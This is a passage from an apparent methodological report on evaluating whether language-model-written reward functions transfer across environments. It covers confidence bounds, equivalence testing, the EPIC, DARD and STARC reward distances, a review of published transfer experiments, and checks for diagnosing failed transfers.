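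The seed used during a search can also distort the measurement of transfer. On the cabinet task, LEARN-Opt's ten programs averaged 0.36 with the search's own seed and 0.15 with new ones. If an experimenter took the source score from the search and the target scores from new seeds, much of the apparent loss in transfer could come from changing the seed rather than the environment.

Choosing the best program by its task score in the target environment gives the system feedback from that environment. Researchers who allow this in a test should report the number of attempts and the average score as well as the best one. Choosing the best program is a legitimate way to use a language model, and a person who needs one working reward may not care about the programs that failed.

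### How many domains a claim needs

More programs and more seeds make the result for the patrol domain more precise, but they provide no evidence about other domains. *Learning POMDP World Models* handles a similar problem with episodes and seeds. It evaluates each training seed in three episodes, which are not independent, so it averages them and calculates uncertainty from the ten seed averages. For the claim that a sentence transfers across domains, the independent unit is the domain. Su and colleagues' Part B has only four domains, one of which may have to serve as the source.

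If the objective would pass in a share *p* of all relevant domains, the chance that it passes in all three targets is *p*³. This chance is 5% when *p* is 0.37, so three passes give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.37 on the pass rate. The objective could therefore still fail in most domains. A lower bound above 0.5 requires five passes without a failure, and one above 0.8 requires fourteen. In the invented table, only patrol has a recovered share above 0.8. One pass out of three gives a lower bound of 0.02, which is practically no information.

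Even these bounds hold only if the domains are a random sample from a defined population. In practice, researchers choose domains where the sentence makes sense and a simulator exists. They could get closer to a random sample by listing every suitable simulator and drawing from the list at random. Variants don't count as separate domains, so running all 27 combinations in Part A would still provide evidence about only one kind of task.

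The same reasoning applies to sentences. Su and colleagues' hypothesis is about language specifications in general, but Part B uses one sentence about coverage. Fourteen passes with that sentence would support a claim only about that sentence. Testing five sentences in three domains each would be less conclusive about any one sentence but more relevant to the hypothesis.

A clear failure in one domain is enough to refute the claim that the sentence always transfers, as long as the engineers succeeded in that domain with the same material.

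### Showing that nothing was lost

Su and colleagues predict "near-zero degradation" in Part A. Finding no statistically significant difference between the source and target scores is not enough to confirm this prediction, because a small or noisy experiment will often produce no significant difference even if the loss is large.

Wang and colleagues tested whether letting a model revise its reward after a trial run improved the success rate. With Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 in a grid world called KeyCorridor, the rate changed by −5.6 points, with a 95% interval from −40.3 to 30.5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in DoorKey-8×8, it changed by 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.3. Neither difference was significant, but the DeepSeek result shows that any change was small, whereas the Haiku result is compatible with a loss of 40 points or a gain of 30.

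In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the target and source scores differ by enough to matter. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, for example 5 points of success rate or 0.1 of the recovered share. The experimenter then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between target and source, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large. A claim of no degradation requires only the test for a loss, since a higher target score is consistent with the claim.

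A narrow margin requires many independent runs, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many. The task also has to be hard enough for a loss to show. DeepSeek's success rate in DoorKey-8×8 was above 99% both before and after revision, and at that level rewards of quite different quality could appear equivalent.

### Comparing the reward functions directly

Task scores measure a reward only indirectly, through the policies trained on it. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a good reward can get a low score because training failed, and that a bad one can still score well if its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. They propose comparing the reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

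Two rewards can differ in scale and in potential-based shaping without changing the best behaviour, so a useful distance should ignore both. EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γR(*s′*, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

A is a random action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution. To see why this works, suppose R consists only of shaping, γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), and let *m* be the average of Φ. The three terms in the brackets then average γ²*m* − γΦ(*s′*), −γ*m* + Φ(*s*) and −γ²*m* + γ*m*. Adding them to R gives zero.

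EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards match perfectly apart from scale and shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The parcel robot makes a convenient example. Reward 1 gives 1 for either bin, reward 2 gives 2 for bin *x* and 0 for bin *y*, and both give 0.5 for handing the parcel to a colleague. Since these rewards depend only on where the parcel ends up, the standard form just subtracts a constant. If the robot acts at random with the original chute, the outcomes are:

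| | Bin *x* | Bin *y* | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of transitions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reward 1 minus its average of 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reward 2 minus its average of 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the two rewards in each column, weighting each product by the column's share of transitions and adding the results gives a covariance of 0.0625. The standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.75, so ρ is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third, and the distance is 0.58. EPIC therefore shows the difference before the chute jams, which task scores can't do.

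Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong. If π\*_A and π\*_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is the total reward as measured by R_A, then

G_A(π\*_A) − G_A(π\*_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution includes the transitions the two policies produce. The bound holds under any dynamics with the same states and actions, as a transfer test requires, but it is loose. For a reward of constant size, it exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance passes 1/8, even with perfect coverage.

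In practice the distance can be more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in a maze, then used each to train a new policy after moving the maze's wall. Two of the rewards had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and their policies did about as well in the new maze as a policy trained on the true reward (average returns of −6.3 and −5.0, against −6.6). The other two rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had average returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

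A fifth reward, designed to produce a misleading distance, was identical to the true one except for a higher value at a false goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 when the coverage came from random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.40 when it came from a mixture of random and expert movement. Its return in the new maze was −29.1. A low distance is therefore reassuring only if the coverage includes the places where the rewards might differ.

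### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC evaluates rewards on random pairs of states, many of which no agent could move between. This is harmless for a simple formula, but a learned reward model may give meaningless scores for a robot that jumps across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are at least roughly possible:

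C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γR(*s′*, A, S″) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ follows from *s* and S″ follows from *s′*. Potential-based shaping still cancels, and in two simulated environments DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did for learned rewards. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use, which limits its value in a test that changes them deliberately.

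Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and also ignore S′-redistribution, the kind of change that separates reward 2 from reward 1 with the original chute. A STARC distance standardises each reward for both transformations, divides it by its size and measures how far apart the results are. One way to standardise is to pick any fixed policy π, calculate its expected future reward V from each state, and use

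C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = E[R(*s*, *a*, S′) − V(*s*) + γV(S′)],

with S′ drawn from the environment's own dynamics.

For the parcel robot, the STARC distance therefore depends on the chute. With the original chute, both rewards give the same average for every action, so the distance is 0. With the jammed chute, reward 1 favours the chute and reward 2 favours the colleague by the same amount, so the distance is as large as possible. The EPIC distance stays at 0.58 if the coverage distribution stays the same. This makes EPIC better for finding hidden differences before the target is known, and STARC better for judging whether they matter in a particular target.

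| Distance | Differences it ignores | Needs the dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and shaping | No | An upper limit on the loss, under any dynamics that the coverage includes |
| DARD | Scale and shaping | Yes | Shaping has no effect, but no proven limit on the loss |
| STARC | Scale, shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss in that environment |

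The lower limit means that when the STARC distance is large, the worst-case loss is also large. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's upper limit because it is relative to the size of the reward, not to the range of results an agent can achieve. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

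STARC is harder to use in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, from the shaped version to the exact opposite of the original reward, at 1.71. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that calculating V can take nearly as much work as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. They also show that EPIC and DARD can be badly wrong when the sample contains few of the possible transitions, and propose a distance that is more robust to this.

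All of these methods need another reward to compare the generated one with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them particularly for datasets that contain the true reward. A transfer test has only an expert's attempt at the true reward, and a generated program could be far from the expert's because it is better or because it is worse. So the distances can help explain a task score but can't replace it. They can also measure how much the programs in the paraphrase test differ from each other.

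### Why no distance compares a warehouse with a road network

Calculating any of these distances requires evaluating both rewards on the same transition. A warehouse reward is undefined for a car entering a junction, and Gleave and colleagues define equivalence only for a fixed set of states and actions. Someone could first build a mapping between the domains, as Hua and colleagues do with reward machines, but the distance would then depend on the mapping as much as on the rewards. Matching the junction to a different warehouse event could turn a small distance into a large one.

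In Part B, the experimenter can therefore compare each generated program with the engineers' programs for the same domain, but not the warehouse program with the traffic program. Even within a domain, if a program keeps a memory, for example to reward picking up a key only the first time, the experimenter has to add that memory to the state before any of the formulas apply.

Su and colleagues propose measuring the semantic similarity of the four reward programs, which doesn't require shared states because it compares only text. But similar text doesn't indicate a similar objective. For example, Rewards 1 and 2 for the parcel robot could be two lines of code that differ only in a couple of numbers. Gleave and colleagues give an example of the reverse, two rewards for a small grid that look quite different but have an EPIC distance of 0.

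Across domains, the similarity score may even be higher for the worse program. A model that copied its sensor formula into the patrol simulator would get a higher similarity score than one that worked out what coverage means there. The model's stated interpretations and the task score are better evidence of transfer.

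## What published transfer tests have found

Several researchers have tested whether a reward derived from language works outside the setting where they developed it. They all call the result generalisation, but they carried over different things. Two projects reused a reward program unchanged, three reused a trained reward model unchanged, and one transferred a policy to the new setting. In another, a language model wrote new rewards for new tasks. Most changes to the environment were small, such as another kitchen, rougher ground or different objects on the table.

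### One reward program for unseen kitchens and battles

Urgun's GARDEN experiment is the most thorough of these tests of a frozen reward program. It uses two families of scenarios. In Overcooked, two cooks earn 20 points for every dish they deliver. In SMAX, a fast reimplementation of a combat benchmark based on StarCraft, a team has to destroy every enemy unit while at least one of its own survives. Urgun developed one reward program per family on three scenarios and held out two others:

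| Family | Development | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked (kitchen layouts) | Cramped Room, Bottleneck, Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit |
| SMAX (allies against enemies) | 8 against 9 with a fixed mix of units, 5 against 6 marines, 5 against 5 random units | 10 against 11 marines, 10 against 10 random units |

A language model with command-line access wrote the programs. It could read the environment's code, including the default reward, inspect recordings and training curves, write its own analysis scripts, and order up to two trial training runs per candidate. It wrote six candidates for each family, and a fixed rule picked the one with the largest average improvement over the default reward across the three development scenarios. Urgun froze that program and trained new policies on it from scratch in the held-out scenarios, with ten seeds in each.

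The default reward is the task reward plus shaping written by the benchmark's designers, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient into a pot. The generated program replaced only the shaping. For SMAX, Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same number of candidates and trial runs. In the "fixed diagnostics" search, the model received only standard training reports. In the Eureka-inspired search, it refined the best program from the previous round using statistics on each reward component.

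The table gives Overcooked scores as a percentage of the default reward's score, and SMAX scores as win rates in percent:

| Training reward | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit | 10 against 11 marines | 10 against 10 random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 100 | 27.3 | 74.6 |
| Eureka-inspired search | not run | not run | 87.6 | 70.8 |
| Fixed diagnostics | not run | not run | 91.2 | 77.1 |
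| GARDEN | 158.2 | 152.5 | 96.1 | 83.6 |

GARDEN's frozen programs outperformed the default reward in all four held-out scenarios, raising Overcooked scores by 58.2% and 52.5% and the mean SMAX win rate from 51.0% to 89.9%.

Most of GARDEN's improvement in SMAX comes from the marine battle, where its win rate rose by 68.8 points. All three searches gained at least 60 points there, so the default reward must be poor in that battle, and gains there don't distinguish an excellent program from a fairly good one. The battle with random units is more informative, because GARDEN gained 9.0 points, the fixed diagnostics gained 2.5, and the Eureka-inspired program lost 3.8.

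That loss is a real example of the problem with pass marks based on a simple ratio. The Eureka-inspired program reached 95% of the default reward's win rate (70.8 divided by 74.6), which would easily pass an 80% threshold. But a user would have done at least as well by keeping the default reward. The 3.8-point difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 2, but even a tie would mean the redesign had achieved nothing in this scenario.

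Urgun didn't train policies on the bare task reward in the held-out scenarios, so readers can't calculate the recovered share, which is the part of an expert's improvement over that reward that a generated reward achieves. Training those policies would take 40 more runs, and Urgun has published the code. The runs would be useful because the default shaping may be a weak baseline. In Overcooked, the benchmark's reference settings fade out the shaping during training, but Urgun kept it constant, as he did for the generated program. Cooks who keep earning points for ingredients may have less reason to finish dishes. The gains of more than 50% are therefore over a version of the default reward that the benchmark's settings don't use.

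The ten seeds also measure only how much training varies. That variation was large in Counter Circuit, where the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points between policies trained on the same program. Urgun ran each search once, so how much the search itself varies is unknown. One case from development suggests that it could vary a lot. In the battle of 5 marines against 6, a policy trained on an early draft of the reward won 22 of 256 episodes. The model then studied recordings of the fights and revised the reward, and a policy trained on the next draft won 238 with the same seed and training budget. The final selection would have removed the worse draft, but with only six candidates per search, GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over the fixed diagnostics might disappear if the searches were repeated. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, while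 each of the simpler searches made 18.

These tests change the layout and team size, which is the second grade on the scale of environment change. The held-out battles are larger versions of battles the model had worked on, with ten marines against eleven instead of five against six. One of the held-out battles had also appeared in Urgun's pilots. Forced Coordination is a bigger change, because a counter separates the two cooks and neither can do the whole job alone.

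Developing the reward on three scenarios may have helped, as the theory of learning from several experts suggests, but Urgun didn't include a program developed on a single scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did. The experiment also doesn't control for memory. Both benchmarks are public, so the model may have already known good rewards for them. This matters less for reuse, since a remembered reward that works in an unseen kitchen is still reusable, but it would matter a great deal if someone cited the result as evidence that the model had understood a sentence.

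### Walking on ground the reward wasn't written for

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MoVLR, a system that develops rewards for a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. MoVLR starts from a description such as "walking forward with an upright posture". A controller moves the body to maximize the current reward. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, generates feedback on the gait from video, and a language model then edits the reward code. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

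They then took the rewards they had developed on flat ground and used them without changes on rough ground, on a slope, and with a body whose leg muscles they had weakened. The comparison was with rewards that MoVLR had developed for each of these settings. The score is the distance walked in ten seconds:

| Setting | Reward made for the setting | Reward from flat ground | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
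| Rough ground | 2.76 m | 2.41 m | 87% |
| Slope | 2.25 m | 1.99 m | 88% |
| Weakened leg muscles | 4.8 m | 5.12 m | 107% |

A loss of 12% or 13% is modest, and a user might accept it to avoid another round of reward design. The result for the weakened body is odd, because a search in that setting could in principle have found the flat-ground reward or something better. Either the search stopped too early or the difference is noise, and Soedarmadji and colleagues give no measure of spread for these distances. In either case, a reward designed for a setting isn't necessarily the best one for it, and the ratios of 87% and 88% might be lower if the comparison rewards were better developed.

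This test also lacks a baseline with a simpler reward. A body trained only for forward speed might cover some distance over rough ground, and without knowing how far, it's hard to say how much the more detailed reward terms for balance, posture and foot placement contributed after transfer.

The controller also makes transfer easier than it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning. It is a planner that simulates many short futures in the current environment and picks the posture that leads to the best one. Its plans therefore account for a slope when there is one, and it needs no training run that might end too early, which was the problem with AIRL's reward in the navigation task. Soedarmadji and colleagues tried one of their rewards, for pouring from a bottle, with a reinforcement learning algorithm instead of the planner. They report that it completed the task without retuning, but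 give no success rate.

MoVLR is also described as generalising to an ostrich. That result seems to come from running the whole method again on an ostrich model, so it shows that the method can handle another body. It isn't evidence that a reward for human walking would work for an ostrich.

### New tasks for a familiar robot

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, kept the robot and changed the task. RF-Agent arranges reward programs in a tree, in which each program descends from an earlier one, and a search algorithm decides which branch the language model should develop next. Gao and colleagues were concerned that models might have seen common reward functions in their training data, so they invented two tasks for Ant, the simulated four-legged robot:

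- *Lie down.* Ant has to roll onto its back as quickly and stably as possible, with its feet in the air.
- *Patrol and return.* Ant has to run to a checkpoint, turn around and come back to where it started.

They compared RF-Agent with Eureka and with Revolve, which keeps a population of reward programs and combines the better ones. All three used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The scores are success rates:

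| Task | Bare task reward | Eureka | Revolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie down | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Patrol and return | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The generated rewards did much better than the bare task reward. The model probably didn't just reproduce a published reward for the patrol task. Lying down is less novel, because Xie and colleagues had already trained a simulated Ant to do it in 2023, in work that Gao and colleagues cite. Gao and colleagues' belly-up version is different, but a model could have picked up the general idea from the earlier one.

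RF-Agent searched for a new reward for each task, using the task score as feedback, so no fixed reward was carried over from one task to another. The result therefore supports the claim that the procedure works beyond well-known tasks, which is a useful control for recall. It doesn't show what would happen to either reward, or to either sentence, in a different environment. Ant's code presumably also used the usual names, so the model could still rely on them.

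Gao and colleagues left out a human baseline because they considered it infeasible to write expert rewards for such novel tasks. But an engineer could have written rewards from the same task description and code. The invented tasks would have suited this comparison well, because no engineer would have had years of experience with them. Without that baseline, 0.82 could be close to what a person would achieve or far below it.

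### The case for moving rewards between robots

The rewards discussed so far were all written as code. A learned reward model needs only a task sentence and images or video of the robot, so it can run in environments where a reward program would crash because the variables it uses are missing.

Researchers were working on this before language models wrote rewards. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Levine and two colleagues added language to inverse reinforcement learning, so that the learned reward depended on an instruction. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) names that paper as the closest earlier work.

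*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues for transferring rewards instead of policies. It separates what a robot should accomplish from how the robot does it. A policy that turns language directly into movements depends on one robot's body, sensors and controller, and training it takes many demonstrations on that robot. An open drawer looks much the same whichever robot opened it, so a reward model can learn from videos of any robot. A policy trained on such a reward can also outperform the demonstrations, whereas a policy that only imitates them is limited by the demonstrators' skill.

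One reward model scores how well a video matches a caption. It is trained to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, and to raise the score as a successful video progresses. The researchers added this score to the bare task reward and trained policies for a simulated robot arm in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks.

This is the only one of the experiments with both a floor and an expert baseline. Alakuijala and colleagues report success rates for the bare task reward, and they measured every method at the point in training where Meta-World's hand-written reward solves the task, which they define as a success rate of at least 98%. Taking 98% as the expert's score gives a rough recovered share. For the tasks they classed as hard, the results are:

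| Videos used to train the reward model | Test tasks | Bare task reward | With the reward model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 Meta-World tasks | 13 tasks from the training set | 62% | 91% | 0.81 |
| 40 Meta-World tasks | 4 unseen tasks | 42% | 79% | 0.66 |
| Other robots only | 13 Meta-World tasks | 62% | 72% | 0.28 |

The model recovered about two thirds of the expert's advantage on unseen tasks with the same arm. This improvement is probably real, since the standard errors are 8 to 10 points. On two easier unseen tasks, the success rate was 58%, compared with 39% for the bare task reward, but the standard error of 22 points makes that comparison almost useless.

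The row for other robots covers the most ambitious transfer in any of these experiments. The training videos show various real robots in various places, and the test used a simulated arm that the model had never seen. The gain was 10 points on the hard tasks, with a standard error of about 7, and 1 point on the easy ones. Alakuijala and colleagues emphasise that policies trained with this reward learned about twice as fast as those trained with the task reward alone. But by the table's measure of success, most of the benefit disappeared when the robots and the setting changed. Even in this experiment, the training and test tasks both involved manipulating objects.

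These results are from 2024, and newer vision models may do better. The argument for separating the goal from the movements still holds, but it shows only that a reward *can* be independent of the robot. Tests like these are needed to find out whether a particular network has learned such a reward.

### A model that saw drawers open but not close

Krack and colleagues tested a much smaller change. Their model combines a general-purpose image encoder, DINOv3, with a sentence encoder. They kept both fixed and trained only a small network on top. The network learned to predict which of two camera images had the higher reward under the simulator's own formula, using pairs of images from 24 simulated tasks.

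The main measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the state with the higher true reward. Random guessing would reach 0.5. Krack and colleagues tried three kinds of change:

- *New wording.* With paraphrases of the task sentences that the model had not seen in training, accuracy fell by only 0.002.
- *A new task with a familiar object.* The training set included opening a drawer but not closing one. On closing the drawer, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51.
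- *A real robot.* For picking up a cube, the scores seemed to rise sensibly in recordings of successful attempts. There was no true reward to compare them with, so this is only a visual impression.

According to the abstract, the model's performance in new settings indicates that it "learns task semantics". The paraphrase result is weak support for this, because a model that ignored the sentence would also pass. In addition, the training data already included several wordings of each task, and the sentence encoder's earlier training probably placed similar sentences close together.

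Closing the drawer is close to a reversal test, because "open" becomes "close" while the object stays the same. The training set included both opening and closing doors and windows, so a model that had learned what closing means in general should have had a good chance with the drawer. The tested model's accuracy on that task was hardly better than guessing.

Krack and colleagues suggest that the model's poor result on random movements may come from how the simulator rewards closing the drawer. That reward is mostly all or nothing, while their model gives gradual scores. During random movements the true reward is almost always zero, so there is no real order for the model to reproduce. The model did much better on recordings of an expert closing the drawer, where its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. For expert recordings of the training tasks, the correlation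 was 0.94.

The explanation is only partly convincing. Krack and colleagues say, when they introduce pairwise accuracy, that they leave out pairs with nearly equal rewards. If they did so here too, most of the remaining pairs would compare a closed drawer with one that isn't closed, and a useful reward model has to tell those apart. The good result on expert recordings may also overstate the model's ability, because the arm in such recordings usually gets closer to success over time. A score that mostly tracked how close the gripper was to the drawer might do fairly well there.

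Krack and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks, all from the training set. Training a policy to close the drawer would have helped to show whether the model's scoring errors on that task would mislead it. They used the model's score as a potential for reward shaping, which should leave the best behaviour unchanged as long as the cameras show everything relevant. Poor scores on the drawer task might therefore have slowed learning without teaching the wrong behaviour. If the score had been the whole reward, the same errors could have done much more harm.

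### Translating new objects into old ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), by contrast, leaves the learned reward unchanged and alters its input. The paper starts with the example of a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag. A reward learned from this may apply only to paintbrushes, which would leave the robot with no sensible way to choose between moulding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber when it later finds them on the table.

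GIFT handles this in two steps. A language model first compares the person's demonstrations with other movements in the same scene and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". For a new scene, the language model then identifies which objects matter for that intent. It treats the clay as the paintbrush and the other two objects as distractions, and the old reward scores the scene with this substitution. Hua and colleagues' reward machines also needed a mapping between two environments, but GIFT's mapping changes only which object is which and leaves positions and movements as they are.

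Amin and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation: carrying a mug without passing over electronics, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured win rate, which is how often the reward was higher for whichever of two trajectories a person with the given intent would prefer. They compared GIFT with three other ways to match objects: by appearance, by similarity of their descriptions, and by asking the same language model without telling it the intent. GIFT's win rate was 20% better than the next best method for the backpack and the drawer, and 7% better for the mug and the spill.

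The version without the intent is a valuable control because it removes only the task sentence. It often dismissed relevant objects as distractions, so the sentence evidently gave the model information it couldn't get from the objects alone. The backpack and the drawer each had two possible intents. A person might want either art supplies or reading material in the backpack, for example, and the correct matches depend on which. The same test, with a fixed environment and a changed goal, would also be useful for rewards written as code.

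But the experiment gives little evidence about training, because Amin and colleagues used the reward only to rank finished trajectories and never trained a new policy on it. A policy in training would try many strange movements, and a reward that ranks sensible trajectories correctly may still reward some of the strange ones. In simulation, the "human" preferences came from a known reward function. On a real robot arm, the researchers used the reward to choose among four trajectories, one for each object. It favoured the clay in one task and a valuable phone in another.

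GIFT also received the names of the objects as text, so it didn't have to recognise them. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may be wrong in practice, and that the language model's description of the intent is sometimes too broad or too narrow. For example, "pack art supplies" and "pack things for painting" both fit a demonstration with a paintbrush, but only "pack art supplies" includes the clay.

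### A progress reward whose policy did the travelling

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward written as code rather than a trained reward model. GPT-4o divides a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes a function Φ that measures how far the robot has got. The reward for each move is potential-based shaping with Φ as the potential, plus a bonus for success. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded the robot directly for its level of progress, the success rate rose and then fell while the total reward kept climbing, a failure similar to that of the arm that hovers near the cabinet handle.

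In their generalisation test, they trained policies on one Meta-World task and ran them on others. A policy that had learned to open a faucet, for example, had to close a drawer, press a button and press the button on a coffee machine. All the methods they compared did worse on the new tasks, but theirs declined the least. Its performance fell much more when the policy no longer received the short description of the current step as an input. So the language seems to have helped the policy recognise what familiar and new tasks had in common, as the object descriptions did in Narasimhan and colleagues' video games. The test did not apply the reward to the new tasks, so it does not show whether Φ would work on them.

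A test of Φ itself in a new environment would be easy to interpret. If the experimenter defined the success bonus correctly there, even a bad Φ could not change the best policy, so the test would show only whether Φ made learning faster or slower than the bonus alone.

### How far the tests reached

| Source | What carried over | How far | Comparisons and controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
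| Urgun | Reward program | New layouts and larger teams | Default reward and two other searches, ten seeds; no bare task reward | Better than the default in all four scenarios |
| Soedarmadji and colleagues | Reward program | New terrain, weakened muscles | Rewards made for each setting; no bare task reward | 87%, 88% and 107% of the distance |
| Gao and colleagues | The method only | New tasks for the same robot | Bare task reward, invented tasks; no expert | Success rates of 0.73 and 0.82, against 0.12 and 0.05 |
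| Alakuijala and colleagues | Reward model | Unseen tasks; other robots | Bare task reward and expert reward | Recovered share on hard tasks of 0.66 for unseen tasks and 0.28 across robots |
| Krack and colleagues | Reward model | Paraphrases; closing a drawer instead of opening it | The simulator's own reward; no policies trained on the new task | Almost no loss for paraphrases, near chance for the drawer |
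| Amin and colleagues | Learned reward, with new objects mapped to old ones | New objects and arrangements | Matching by looks, by description, and without the intent; no policies trained | 7% to 20% better than the next best method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Policy | New tasks for the same arm | Policies from other methods | All got worse, theirs the least |

The best evidence for near transfer comes from reward programs. Urgun and Soedarmadji and colleagues tried seven held-out settings, and a program written for related settings remained useful in all of them. An engineer with a family of similar kitchens or terrains can reasonably try an existing program before running another search. But the seven settings come from only three families, so the lower bound on the share of families where this works is 0.37, as it was for three domains. Successful transfers are probably also easier to publish.

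Near transfer isn't guaranteed either. The reward model did badly at closing a drawer after learning to open it, although this looks like a smaller step than moving to a new kitchen. The programs also had an advantage over the drawer model. Urgun's program could read the exact state of the game and only had to supply helpful shaping, because the task reward stayed correct in every scenario. The drawer model had to work out what counted as success from pictures and a sentence.

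None of the seven experiments moved an objective between domains as different as a warehouse and a road network. The largest change was from real robots to a simulated arm, and transfer there brought little benefit. The published results don't test far transfer, so they neither support nor contradict Su and colleagues' prediction about it.

These studies also hardly test whether a task sentence transfers, which is what Su and colleagues' claim is about. Soedarmadji and colleagues probably came closest when they developed separate rewards for flat, rough and sloping ground, presumably from much the same instruction to walk forward. But they revised each reward over repeated rounds of feedback in its own setting, so we can't tell how much the sentence contributed to the good results.

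## Finding the cause of a failed transfer

In the invented scores for the four domains, agents scored barely higher with the sensor reward than with the bare task reward, and lower with the traffic reward. Either result could mean that the model misread the sentence, or that it understood the sentence perfectly but wrote a reward that agents almost never receive, or confused two variables in the simulator. The experimenter has to rule out causes like the last two before concluding that the model misunderstood the task.

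### Nine causes and five checks

At least nine causes can produce the same low score. The examples here all use the coverage sentence:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentence | "Redundancy" might mean overlapping sensor ranges or duplicate reports of one event |
| Missing facts about the target | The prompt leaves out that the sensors' batteries run down |
| Misuse of the programming interface | The program treats an angle as degrees when the simulator uses radians |
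| Correct reward, too sparse to learn from | The program pays only when the sensors cover the whole area at once |
| Reward that pays for idling | Patrol robots earn points for every step they spend in a rarely visited spot, so they park there |
| Search overfitted to the source | A frozen program contains a distance that suited only the source's floor plan |
| Too little training | The policies are still improving when the budget runs out |
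| Flawed task score | The score counts a spot as visited only if a robot stops there |
| Misreading of the task | The program rewards robots for staying close together |

Five checks separate most of these. They begin with causes that have nothing to do with language and end with the sentence itself:

1. *Train a policy on an expert's reward in the target.* If that fails too, the cause may be too little training, or a task that no reward of this form can teach.
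2. *Have the generated reward rank recordings that people have ranked.* This separates a correct reward that is too sparse from one that pays for the wrong behaviour, such as idling. It can also expose an overfitted search or a flawed task score.
3. *Complete the description of the interface and generate new programs.* If the scores recover, the model lacked facts or misused the interface.
4. *Ask the model which of two outcomes meets the goal.* A wrong answer suggests a misreading, and a right one suggests a mistake in the code.
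5. *Give the same sentence to several engineers.* If they read it in different ways, the sentence is ambiguous.

Any fix should stay in place during later checks, because when a failure has two causes, fixing only one may change nothing.

### Can any reward work in this target?

An experimenter who ran the first check before the test already has the answer. The expert may know everything about the target, including how the task score works.

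Wang and colleagues show how much such a comparison can explain. They used 13 simulated environments. Nine were grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, where the agent gets a reward only for finishing, two were reaching tasks for a robot arm, and two were robots that run or hop. Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards from a basic description, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions after short trial runs. These are the average success rates, in percent, for the 11 environments that have a success measure:

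| Environment | Bare task reward | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
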